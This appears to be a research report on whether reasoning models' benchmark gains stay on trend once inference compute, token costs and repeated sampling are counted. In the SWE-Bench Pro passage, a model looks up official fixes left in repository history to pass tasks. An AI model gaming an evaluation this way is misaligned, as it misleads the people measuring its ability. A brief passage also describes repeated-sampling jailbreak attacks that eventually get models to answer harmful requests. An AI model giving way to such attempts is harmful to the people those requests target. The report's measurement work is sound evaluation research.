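# Whether reasoning-model gains stay on trend once inference compute is counted

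## What reasoning models are and what "on trend" means here

A reasoning model is a large language model that works through a problem in writing, often at great length, before it gives an answer. OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, and other developers soon followed. These models scored far above their predecessors on tests of mathematics, science and programming, but they also used far more computing power on each question. Researchers have disagreed ever since about how much of the improvement remains once that extra computing is counted.

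The dispute began with results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a fifteen-problem exam for the strongest high-school students in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company's general-purpose model GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of the problems on the 2024 exams (1.8 out of 15). Its new model o1 solved 74% (11.1 out of 15) with a single attempt at each problem.

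The 12% figure for GPT-4o is a little uncertain. An appendix to the same announcement gives 9.3% for a single attempt and 13.4% when the most common of 64 answers counted, and OpenAI did not explain there how it got 12%. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 is very large with any of these figures. The compute behind the scores matters more. Unless it noted otherwise, OpenAI ran o1 on "the maximal test-time compute setting", and it did not disclose how much compute that setting or GPT-4o used.

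The claim to test is that the jump appears because such comparisons ignore how much inference compute each model used per question. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, four months before the o1 announcement. If the claim is right, GPT-4o with inference compute similar to o1's would have closed much of the gap, and the rest might be about four months of ordinary progress. The opposing view is that o1 could do things GPT-4o could not have done with any amount of inference compute.

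### Tokens, chains of thought and the cost of an answer

Language models read and write text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token in English averages about three-quarters of a word. A model writes its output one token at a time, and each new token takes another pass through the network, so longer output takes more computation. Inference compute, which OpenAI calls "test-time compute", is the compute a model uses each time it answers, as opposed to the compute used to train it.

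A chain of thought is the working that a model writes out before its answer. It helps because each new token can build on the text already written, so the model can split a calculation into steps. Ordinary models such as GPT-4o can write one too, though usually a short one. o1 differed because it went through a further stage of training, which this report calls reasoning training.

The developer takes an ordinary model, called the starting model, and gives it problems with answers that a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a numerical solution or a coding task with tests. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, and the program marks the answer right or wrong. Over many rounds, reinforcement learning, or training by reward, makes the kinds of reasoning that led to right answers more likely. OpenAI reported that o1 learned in this way to catch its own mistakes,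 break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the first one stalled. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the problems or the amount of compute. A model released without this stage, such as GPT-4o, is a non-reasoning model.

Two things therefore changed between GPT-4o and o1. Training altered the model, and the altered model wrote much more before answering. OpenAI's announcement included two charts in which o1's accuracy on AIME climbs smoothly, one with more training compute and the other with more inference compute. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and have no numbers. Toby Ord explains in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that a straight line on such an axis means each equal gain in accuracy multiplies the compute by a constant factor, so what looks like steady progress requires steeply rising amounts of compute.

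Users mostly meet inference compute as a bill. The text a reasoning model writes before its final answer consists of thinking tokens, which OpenAI calls reasoning tokens. Developers who use the models through the company's programming interface cannot see these tokens, as OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains, but they pay for them at the same rate as for the visible answer. The cost per task is then simple to work out:

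cost per task = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

Reasoning tokens are billed as output tokens. An answer on OpenAI's developer forum, under the heading *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives the example of a model that uses 3,000 reasoning tokens and returns a 300-token answer, for a total of about 3,300 billed output tokens. OpenAI's *o1* page, which now marks the model as deprecated, lists a price of $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 200-token question (roughly 150 words) would cost $0.003 and the output $0.198, about 20 cents in all. Without the reasoning tokens, a reply of the same length would cost the user about 2 cents.

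For roughly the extra 18 cents, a model at the same per-token price could have written ten separate short answers instead. Much of the argument over reasoning models is about which is the better use of the money.

Dollars are an imperfect measure of compute because prices include the seller's margin, and a company can cut them without changing the model. Raw token counts are worse when models differ in size, because a token from a large model takes more computation than a token from a small one. The o1 page lists the smaller o1-mini at $1.10 per million input tokens, against $15 for o1. OpenAI also warns customers that a low price per token does not guarantee a low bill, since one model may generate far more tokens than another on the same task. Cost per task accounts for both price and token count, which makes it the most useful public measure, though it is still a proxy for compute, which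 developers rarely disclose.

### Three ways to compare two models

Some invented numbers help here. Suppose that an older and a newer model take the same test at several budgets, with these scores:

| Cost per task | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 20% | not tested |
| $0.10 | 30% | 50% |
| $1.00 | 40% | 70% |

The simplest comparison takes each model's best score, however much inference compute it used, which here gives 70% against 40%. Often, though, the only published score for an older model comes from a low-compute setting, and then the headline would be 70% against 20%. The AIME comparison was of this sort. Comparing best scores is a fair way to find out what AI systems can now do, which people worried about dangerous capabilities have good reason to ask, but it can't show how much of a gain comes from a better model and how much from more inference compute.

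Comparing scores at equal cost removes the difference in spending, but the size of the lead still depends on the budget chosen. The newer model leads by 20 points at ten cents and by 30 points at a dollar. The comparison also requires running both models at overlapping budgets, which developers often have not done. Ord raised this problem with OpenAI's results for o3, the successor to o1, on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI. All the o3 runs cost far more than the o1 runs, so the published chart did not allow a comparison at equal cost.

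The third way is to fix the score and compare the costs. The newer model reaches 50% for ten cents. The older one gains ten points with every tenfold increase in spending, so it would need $10 to reach 50% if its line continued, a hundred times as much. The advantage is smaller at 30%. The newer model gains 20 points per tenfold increase, so it would reach 30% for one cent if its line extended back that far, a tenth of the older model's cost. A claim that one model is "a hundred times cheaper" than another therefore has to specify the score.

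Both of those ratios also depend on extending a line past the last measurement. If the older model levelled off at 45%, no amount of money would take it to 50%, and the ratio would be undefined. Forethought's essay distinguishes three ways a new model can improve on an older one. It can shift the whole curve to the left, so that every score costs less by the same factor, make the curve steeper, or raise the level at which the curve flattens out. Ord was fairly unimpressed by the leftward shift and thought much more highly of the other two. That ranking makes sense for a single improvement in an algorithm, but AI's steady progress over the years has included large leftward shifts, and a big enough one arriving in a few months would still be a break from the trend.

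### Measuring a jump in years of progress

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the previous rate of progress. In computer chess, for example, record ratings rose in 2007 by a bit more than five years' worth of earlier progress, according to its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. This report sizes jumps the same way. A new model is on trend if, on a stated measure, it is no more advanced than the field would have been by its release date at earlier rates of progress. If it is more advanced, the size of the jump is the number of years by which it is ahead.

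With costs at equal score the arithmetic is short. If a new model reaches some score at 1/F of the old cost, and the cost of a fixed score had been falling by a factor of r each year, the improvement is worth

years of progress = ln F / ln r

If costs fall fourfold a year, the hundredfold advantage in the invented table equals 3.3 years of progress at the trend rate. If the newer model had appeared four months after the older one, it would be about three years ahead of trend.

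Ord applied this reasoning in the opposite direction, to argue that a jump was smaller than it looked. He took an estimate from Epoch, an institute that tracks trends in AI, that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year. Hardware was also getting about 1.4 times cheaper a year, which makes roughly fourfold in total. The most expensive version of o3 had used more than 1,000 times the inference compute of the cheapest version of o1, and a factor of 1,000 at fourfold a year comes to about five years. So in his view, the o3 result showed what ordinary budgets would buy around 2030, and people who attributed the whole gain to three months of progress had misread it. He acknowledged that the threefold estimate is uncertain and that it describes savings in training, which may not carry over to inference. At threefold a year the same gap is worth more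 than six years, and at tenfold a year exactly three. The rest of the analysis therefore depends partly on how fast the cost of a fixed score has really been falling, which a later section covers.

The choice of trend can matter even more than the rate. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) reports on 37 technological trends that AI Impacts examined. Ten events in those trends were each clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress, and five more were worth between ten and a hundred years. One of the ten was the SS Great Eastern, a steamship of the 1850s that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Measured against a straight-line or exponential trend in the size of British warships, it was about 400 years early. But warship sizes had been growing faster than exponentially, and measured against a curve that allows for this, the ship was only 11 to 13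 years early.

Changing what one measures can have the same effect. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, was an enormous leap for short messages. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by sea, and Grace thought the telegraph might have been no progress at all for long messages. Reasoning models raise the same difficulty. Scores on a mathematics exam, cost per solved problem and the length of task a model can finish each have their own trend, and the same release may be far ahead of one trend and in line with another. Researchers also express the gain as extra training compute, which is another measure.

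### Why it matters whether progress is gradual or sudden

People have disputed whether AI advances in small or large steps since long before reasoning models existed. The main statement of the gradual view is *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. It argues that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI system, somebody will have built a slightly worse one, because the worse one is easier to build and already very valuable. Christiano expressed this as an economic prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If so, governments and researchers will have seen powerful AI at work, and had some time to respond, before the most dangerous systems arrive.

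Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the sudden view, replies that small changes in design can have enormous effects. Humans, for example, differ little from chimpanzees genetically, but only humans build spacecraft. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

A mathematics score cannot settle a disagreement about world output, but it is relevant because it can add to the record of past jumps. AI Impacts found that jumps worth more than about ten years of progress are rare in any technology, and it was unpersuaded by the arguments that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would be an exception. It said it would consider jumps around the arrival of AGI more likely if recent AI progress included at least one substantial jump on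 a measure that people had already been working hard to improve. Reasoning models are a serious candidate, since people had worked intensely for years to improve scores on mathematics and programming tests before o1. This matters because one company or country would arguably need a large jump to gain a decisive advantage over all others.

The same work contains an argument that applies closely to inference compute, although it predates reasoning models. Some people expect a sudden leap in AI because adding hardware might bring outsized gains. AI Impacts answers that if hardware were such a cheap way to improve, developers would already have been using a lot of it, and the gains would have come gradually. The exception would be if a new opportunity to turn extra hardware into better results suddenly appeared. Reasoning training may have created one in 2024, or the opportunity may have already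 been available to anyone willing to pay for enough attempts by GPT-4o.

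## How accuracy rises with thinking tokens

Reasoning models usually score higher when they write more before answering, and the gains follow a fairly regular pattern. Over the middle of the range, multiplying the thinking tokens by a fixed factor adds about the same number of points each time. Researchers call this a log-linear curve:

score = a + b · log₁₀(T)

Here T is the number of thinking tokens per question, b is the number of accuracy points gained from a tenfold increase in T, and a sets the height of the line. To gain another ten points, the model needs 10^(10/b) times as many tokens.

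Take an invented model that scores 30% with 1,000 thinking tokens and gains 20 points per tenfold increase, so that b is 20 and a is −30. Every further ten points multiply its tokens by about 3.2. At o1's listed price of $60 per million output tokens, the bill per question looks like this:

| Score | Thinking tokens | Cost per question | Added cost of the last ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,000 | $0.06 | |
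| 40% | 3,200 | $0.19 | $0.13 |
| 50% | 10,000 | $0.60 | $0.41 |
| 60% | 32,000 | $1.90 | $1.30 |
| 70% | 100,000 | $6.00 | $4.10 |
| 80% | 316,000 | $19.00 | $13.00 |

Raising accuracy from 70% to 80% takes a hundred times as many thinking tokens as raising it from 30% to 40%, although the two steps look identical on a chart with a logarithmic token axis.

The line can't continue forever in either direction. With 10 tokens the formula gives this model −10%, and with 10 million it gives 110%. Real curves flatten at both ends and form an S, which a second formula describes:

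score = f + (c − f) / (1 + (T₅₀/T)^k)

The floor f is the score from guessing, which is about 0.1% on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and 25% on a test with four options per question. The ceiling c is the best score the model reaches with any number of tokens, T₅₀ is the number of tokens that gets it halfway from floor to ceiling, and k sets the steepness. With a floor of zero, a ceiling of 100% and k at 0.35, accuracy near the middle of the S rises about 20 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, like the straight line above. Going from 50% to 60% still takes about 3.2 times the tokens, but going from 80% to 90% takes ten times, and from 90% to 99% more than 900 times. A model measured near the top of a test will therefore seem to gain much less from thinking than one measured in the middle, even if both use tokens equally well.

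The shape of the accuracy curve depends on the test as well as the model. Some questions need a few hundred tokens and others need hundreds of thousands, and the score at a given budget is roughly the share of questions for which that budget is enough. If the number of tokens needed is spread evenly over several powers of ten, the curve is a straight line when tokens are plotted on a logarithmic axis.

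### OpenAI's charts, and curves with numbers on them

The two charts in OpenAI's o1 announcement appear to show this straight-line trend. Both plot pass@1 on AIME, the share of problems o1 solved with a single attempt at each, so the rise does not come from picking the best of many attempts. OpenAI did not give the inference compute behind the training-compute chart, so readers cannot tell whether o1 was also writing longer chains of thought later in training.

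The bigger gap is that the horizontal axes have no numbers, so nobody can work out b. The same row of dots would fit a model that gains ten points each time its tokens double and one that needs a hundred times the tokens for the same gain.

OpenAI disclosed more about two smaller models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download. Users can set them to low, medium or high reasoning effort. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) plots accuracy against average answer length, including the chain of thought, and reports log-linear returns on most tasks. On AIME, gpt-oss-20b averaged more than 20,000 reasoning tokens per problem.

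Later measurements give enough detail to estimate b. According to *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026), DeepSeek reported that raising the effort setting of its V4.1-Flash model from 25 to 100 lifted its average on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3%, using roughly 2.5 times the output tokens. That is about 23 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so a ten-point gain would take about 2.7 times the tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gained a little less per tenfold increase on *CaveBench* (2026), a physical-reasoning test of 200 questions, each covering a sequence of six events. The share of sequences it got entirely right on its first answer rose from 59.5% to 67.0% to 73.0% as its average output grew from 520 to 1,266 to 3,330 tokens. The first step gained about 19 points per tenfold increase and the second about 14. That looks like the start of the S-curve's upper bend, though with only 200 questions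 the difference could easily be noise.

The pattern also holds for agents, models that work through a task over many steps using tools. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Quality, measured on a rating scale like the one used in chess, kept rising over the whole range, but at most log-linearly, and each system's slope peaked and then declined.

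### Forcing a model to think for longer

Developers rarely explain what an effort setting does inside the model, so the most transparent experiments come from academics who control the length of the reasoning themselves. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary open model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning written by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors and used imitation, without the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used for o1.

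The team then controlled the length of the model's thinking with a method they called budget forcing. When the model went over a token limit, the software inserted the marker that ends the thinking stage, and the model had to give its best answer so far. When the model began to end its thinking too early, the software blocked that marker and added the word "Wait", and the model kept thinking. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry". After "Wait", it reread the word and found three.

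Cutting the model's thinking short lowered accuracy fairly predictably, but extending it had less reliable effects. Adding "Wait" when the model tried to stop raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of 30. Accuracy had leveled off by the sixth blocked attempt to stop, and blocking too many could send the model into repetitive loops. When the researchers instead prompted the model to use up to 512 steps, its text outgrew the context window (the most text it can handle at once) on 12 of the 30 problems, and its score fell sharply.

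A further experiment from the same work shows why comparing a model's long answers with its short ones doesn't measure the value of thinking. The researchers let the model write freely and kept drawing answers until they had one under a given length. Accuracy fell as they raised the limit. They think short answers tend to come from attempts that were on the right track from the start, while long ones often contain a mistake and the model's efforts to recover from it. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how the same attempt would do with more tokens.

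*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) also prompted models with "Wait" and found that accuracy rose at first, then fell past a threshold. It attributes many of the early gains to more varied answers rather than better reasoning. That study covered only mid-sized models, and both experiments made models continue after they would have stopped. A model that has learned to use a large token budget may behave differently, and Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether reinforcement learning would let accuracy keep rising with more tokens.

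### Effort settings, and tasks where more thinking stops helping

By 2026 most developers were selling thinking as a setting, with levels that typically run from none or low up to max. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models at several levels on four tests. Two are question sets: the 2026 AIME and GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. The other two are agentic: Terminal-Bench, with 89 tasks in a computer terminal, and SWE-Bench Pro, in which the model repairs real software. These are some of their accuracy figures, in percent, for two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6:

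| Model and test | None | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, AIME 2026 | 25.3 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| Luna, GPQA Diamond | 64.0 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 88.9 | 90.0 |
| Sol, AIME 2026 | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Sol, Terminal-Bench | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Sol, SWE-Bench Pro (corrected) | 43.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 | 61.4 | 59.1 |

Turning thinking on brings the largest gain in every row. AIME can show little further improvement for a model like Sol, which already gets nearly everything right at low effort.

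Accuracy rises less smoothly in the agentic rows. At xhigh effort on Terminal-Bench, Sol failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed. Sun and colleagues could afford only one run of each agentic task per setting, and when they repeated runs on another test, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, similarly reports that accuracy rose smoothly with effort on the eight reasoning tests but plateaued and dipped at intermediate settings on agentic coding, even though the model wrote more at every step up.

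The original version of SWE-Bench Pro left the software's revision history in place, and that history could contain the official fix. Sol read the fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. Once the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol scored 59.1% at both settings, so its whole gain from effort on this test may have come from looking up the answer. Moonshot's Kimi K3, however, still rose from 54.5% at low to 70.5% at max in the corrected version. With only 44 tasks, each of these percentages is uncertain by about 14 points either way.

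Thinking also helps much less on questions that depend on knowing a fact. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, found that GPT-5.2 gained 1.5 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge exam, when it moved from medium to xhigh effort. Their efficiency ratios imply that this took nearly six times as many tokens. On the 2025 AIME, the same change added 2.3 points for a little over twice as many tokens. Their explanation is that more thinking cannot reliably recover a fact the model doesn't have. They also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on GPQA Diamond fell 1.7 points between high and max effort, although that is only three or four of the 198 questions.

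A small amount of thinking can still help with factual questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 20.1% with no reasoning tokens to 41.4% with an average of 477. Thinking raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same questions from 12.6% to 22.4%, but it also raised the rate of false answers from 29.1% to 48.1%. The paper's title refers to giving a larger thinking budget to a model that is already thinking.

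On some tasks, longer thinking lowers accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models simple questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, surrounded by irrelevant puzzles or computer code. The answer was always two. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy on the version with puzzles fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. DeepSeek's R1 dropped from 70% to 30% with five distractions when the researchers drew five answers to each question and ranked them by length, but not when they set the reasoning budget. The ranking method has the same problem as the free-writing experiment in *s1*, since an answer may be long because the model had gone wrong. The Claude result is better evidence than the R1 result. The researchers designed these tasks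 to provoke failures, and they found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests.

Elsewhere the losses are usually small or have a practical cause. In *MemoReason* (2026), gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on factual questions rose 3.5 points from low to medium effort, then fell 1.6 points at high. *CLASHarness* (2026) had ten models operate a computer within a limit of 20 steps. High effort significantly improved five of them compared with low effort and left four about the same. The tenth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell from 13.5% to 3.0% because it got stuck in repetitive reasoning and used up its steps. A later Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also did worse with more effort on *CaveBench*. Its fully correct first answers fell from 20.5% at medium effort to 6.0% at high, although its reasoning grew by only about 9%. Such a small increase seems unlikely to explain the drop. The effort setting probably changed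 something else about how the model worked, which is a reason for caution about treating effort levels as points on a token curve.

### What a straight line on a logarithmic axis can show

Ord's January 2025 essay for Forethought was partly a reaction to the excitement over OpenAI's charts. People are used to charts like Moore's law, where the vertical axis is logarithmic and a straight line means explosive growth. In OpenAI's charts, it is the costs that grow explosively. Ord pointed out that one would expect the same from brute force, meaning trying the most basic approach over and over.

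When researchers ran ordinary models on the same problems up to thousands of times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, the resulting accuracy curves also looked roughly straight between about 20% and 80%. Ord therefore argued that o1's chart, which had no numbers and no second line for comparison, could not show that o1 was doing anything cleverer. He guessed that it was, since it would otherwise be odd that it had taken so long to develop, but he thought the published data provided little evidence either way. He wanted developers to publish curves for the new model, the old model, brute force and humans over the same range of budgets.

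Ord was right about what the chart could not show. His view that logarithmic returns are inherently disappointing is less well supported, because a straight line on a logarithmic axis can come from the mix of questions. If a test's problems need anything from a hundred tokens to a million, even a solver that wasted no tokens would produce a similar curve. Ord's example of what good progress would look like was a chart by the research organisation METR, which compared human experts and AI models on the same machine-learning research tasks. Its horizontal axis is logarithmic too, and the human curve stands out because it is steeper.

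The two sets of curves also measure different things, which their shapes don't show. o1's curve measures single answers, which a user can take without having to choose among several. The brute-force curves count a problem as solved even if only one answer in a thousand is right, so someone still has to identify the right answer.

Exponential costs are easier to manage when prices also fall exponentially. If token prices fell fourfold a year, the rate Ord used for AI costs overall, the invented model at the start of this section would gain ten points about every ten months on a fixed budget, even if the model itself did not improve.

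### Three ways to improve the curve

The formula helps separate the kinds of improvement that Ord distinguished. Suppose a new model needs only one token for every F tokens the old one used. Its curve moves left, and at any budget T it scores what the old model scored at F × T. In the straight part of the curve, this adds b · log₁₀(F) points at every budget, so a move to the left looks the same as a move upwards. With b at 20, a tenfold saving in tokens gives a 20-point lead. The new model is a more efficient version of the old one, since the old model could match every score by using F times the tokens.

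If the new model's curve is steeper, the saving grows with the score, as in the earlier invented comparison, where the newer model was ten times cheaper at 30% and a hundred times cheaper at 50%. Ord's example of a steeper curve is alpha-beta pruning, which lets game-playing programs skip lines of play that cannot affect their choice. With pruning, the computation needed still rises exponentially, but at half the exponent.

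A higher plateau is the clearest case of a new capability, because the old model can't reach the same accuracy with any number of thinking tokens. A steeper curve also counts as more than a gain in efficiency, though less clearly, because the old model could in principle match it, but the number of tokens needed soon becomes impractically large.

Telling these apart requires measurements at overlapping budgets, extending far enough to show where each curve bends. It also requires a test hard enough that scores can still rise. A higher plateau wouldn't be visible on an AIME exam that Sol nearly completes at low effort. Plateaus can also come from limits other than reasoning ability, such as the context window in the *s1* experiments. Enlarging the window would raise the plateau without making the model better at reasoning.

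Extra training can change how accuracy rises with thinking tokens, as the two gpt-oss models show. OpenAI released them on the same day, and the larger one took about nine times as much compute to train. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared their scores at each effort setting and found the larger model ahead on every benchmark. Its scores also rose faster with added tokens on the harder benchmarks. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as many points per additional token as the smaller model, but the smaller model gained more on a test of customer-service conversations.

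Newer generations of models have higher accuracy curves, but the curves still level off. Ruiloba Portilla averaged the ten best models at each token budget for every half-year period. He found that newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens and, on most tests, could use more tokens before their scores stopped rising. He found no consistent trend in steepness, but this is weak evidence because he describes the slope as points per additional token, which falls on any log-linear curve as budgets grow. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) ran frontier models on seven difficult benchmarks at larger budgets than developers usually report. Newer models did better mainly because they could solve more problems and solved them more reliably, and they were not consistently more token-efficient. Both findings fit a rising plateau better than the same plateau reached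 with fewer tokens.

Neither study isolates the step from GPT-4o to o1. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4o's accuracy at a range of compute budgets, and ordinary models have no effort setting to raise. The usual way to use more inference compute with an ordinary model is to ask it the same question many times.

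## How repeated sampling raises accuracy, and where it stops

Repeated sampling means having a model answer the same question many times. The answers usually differ because the model picks each token partly at random, and one different token early on can lead to a different line of reasoning. Drawing k answers takes about k times as many output tokens as drawing one. How much repeated sampling helps depends heavily on the method for choosing among the answers.

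### pass@k, when one right answer is enough

The most generous way to score repeated sampling is pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of the model's k attempts is correct. The grader checks every attempt against the answer key, so nobody has to choose which one to submit.

Suppose the model solves a certain problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for this problem

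pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 5% and k is 64, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.95^64, or about 4%, so pass@64 is about 96%. That score makes the model seem to have nearly mastered a problem it gets wrong 19 times out of 20.

The 64 attempts contain about three right answers on average. That is enough if software can check each attempt, as it can for code with good tests or a proof written in a formal language. Without a checker, the user has no obvious way to tell the three right answers from the 61 or so wrong ones.

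Lucky guesses also raise pass@k. On a test with four options per question, 16 random guesses include the right one 99% of the time. Even on AIME, 64 random guesses would include the right answer 6% of the time, and 10,000 guesses almost always would. A high pass@k on a short-answer test therefore means little when k is very large.

### Why the average score rises slowly

On any one problem, pass@k approaches 100% quickly once k is large enough. A test contains problems of very unequal difficulty, though, and its average score behaves differently. In this invented test, a quarter of the problems fall into each of four groups, and the model's chance of success on one attempt is ten times lower in each group than in the one before:

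| Attempts per problem | p = 50% | p = 5% | p = 0.5% | p = 0.05% | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 14% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 5% | 0.5% | 36% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 39% | 5% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 39% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99.8% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts adds 22 to 25 points until almost every problem is solved. At each stage, the model finishes solving one group of problems and starts on the next, which takes ten times as many attempts. This makes the whole-test column log-linear in attempts, and accuracy can be log-linear in thinking tokens for the same reason.

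The brute-force curves that Ord compared with o1's come from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, a title that refers to the monkeys who eventually type out Shakespeare. They used five benchmarks:

- GSM8K, school arithmetic word problems
- MATH, harder mathematics problems
- MiniF2F-MATH, proofs in a formal language
- CodeContests, competitive programming
- SWE-bench Lite, repairs to real software

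For the first four, they drew 10,000 answers per problem from Meta's Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Attempts on SWE-bench Lite are much longer, so they drew 250 per problem there, from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct.

Accuracy measured by pass@k rose smoothly on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best published single-attempt system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 43%. Comparing 250 attempts with one is hardly fair, but the researchers also compared prices. Five attempts per problem by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80 in total. With the same software tools, one attempt by GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. The DeepSeek model therefore solved more problems for less money, provided that good tests already existed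 to pick out the successful repair.

Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems could pass a repair on one run and fail it on another, although removing these problems barely changed the results. They also checked 122 CodeContests problems and found that the tests for 35 of them rejected some known correct solutions.

More attempts help little if the chance of success is close to zero. On CodeContests, the success rate of Google's small Gemma-2B model rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. None of the Pythia models, an older family trained on less code, solved any problems in 10,000 attempts.

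Models from the same family had curves of nearly the same shape on a logarithmic axis, differing mainly in horizontal position, with better models further to the left. To gain a given number of points, each model in a family had to multiply its attempts by about the same factor.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out where these curves come from. Using the Pythia results on 128 MATH problems, they confirmed that each problem follows the formula above, so the chance of failing every attempt shrinks exponentially. The average over the problems improves much more slowly. Near the top of the curve, the share of problems still unsolved falls roughly as

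unsolved share ≈ a · k^(−b)

where a and b are constants for a given model and test. If b is 1, halving the unsolved share takes twice as many attempts, and if b is 0.5 it takes four times as many.

They proved that, under mild assumptions, this slow decline appears if and only if the test contains enough problems with tiny success rates, distributed in a particular way near zero. In repeated attempts to make models answer harmful requests, most models showed the slow decline as the number of attempts grew. Llama 3 8B was an exception. It answered every request within the permitted number of attempts, and with no highly resistant requests left, the attacks' success rate rose faster.

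This is also why extrapolating pass@k is risky. A hundred failed attempts can't show whether the model would solve a problem once in a thousand tries or once in a million, yet these problems determine the score at large k. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this forecasting problem, and any such forecast depends on an assumption about problems the model has never solved.

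### Majority vote

In majority vote, also called self-consistency, the model answers a question k times, a program extracts the final answer from each attempt, and the user gets the most common one. This requires no answer key or checker, but the program must be able to match the answers with each other, so the method works for a number or a multiple-choice letter but not for an essay.

In the earlier example, the right answer turns up about three times in 64 attempts. If the wrong answers are scattered over dozens of different numbers, three votes might be enough to win. But if a tempting mistake leads the model to the same wrong answer 30% of the time, that answer gets about 19 votes and the vote almost certainly fails, even though pass@64 is 96%. Drawing more answers makes failure even more likely. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that as the number of answers grows, the chance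 that the right answer gets more votes than a particular wrong one approaches 100% if the right one is more probable and zero if it is less probable.

A model's average accuracy therefore doesn't determine how much voting will help it. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, studied questions with two possible answers, where taking the majority of three votes changes a success rate of q to 3q² − 2q³. Two models could each score 70% with single answers. If one has a 70% chance on every question, three votes take it to 78.4% and a very large number of votes to almost 100%. If the other always gets the same 70% of questions right and the rest wrong, it stays at 70% with any number of votes.

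Asking each question twice helps tell these cases apart. Liu proved that voting over three answers must raise average accuracy if pairs of answers with exactly one right are more than twice as common as pairs with both wrong. In tests on pairs of sentences, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing, one model was less accurate than another with single answers but more accurate after voting.

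On hard reasoning tests the gains from voting can be large. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, collected at least 80 answers per problem from each of 11 open reasoning models and estimated what a vote over unlimited answers would score. These are some of the results:

| Model and test | One answer | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, AIME 2025 | 74.4% | 90.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, GPQA Diamond | 64.2% | 72.2% |
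| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| Datarus-R1-14B, AIME 2025 | 37.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 85.8% | 90.0% |

Voting raised every model's accuracy on every reported test. The results exclude answers that the software could not read, which the paper acknowledges favors some of the weaker models. Even with unlimited votes, gpt-oss-20b gets three of the 30 AIME problems wrong because its most common answer to each is wrong.

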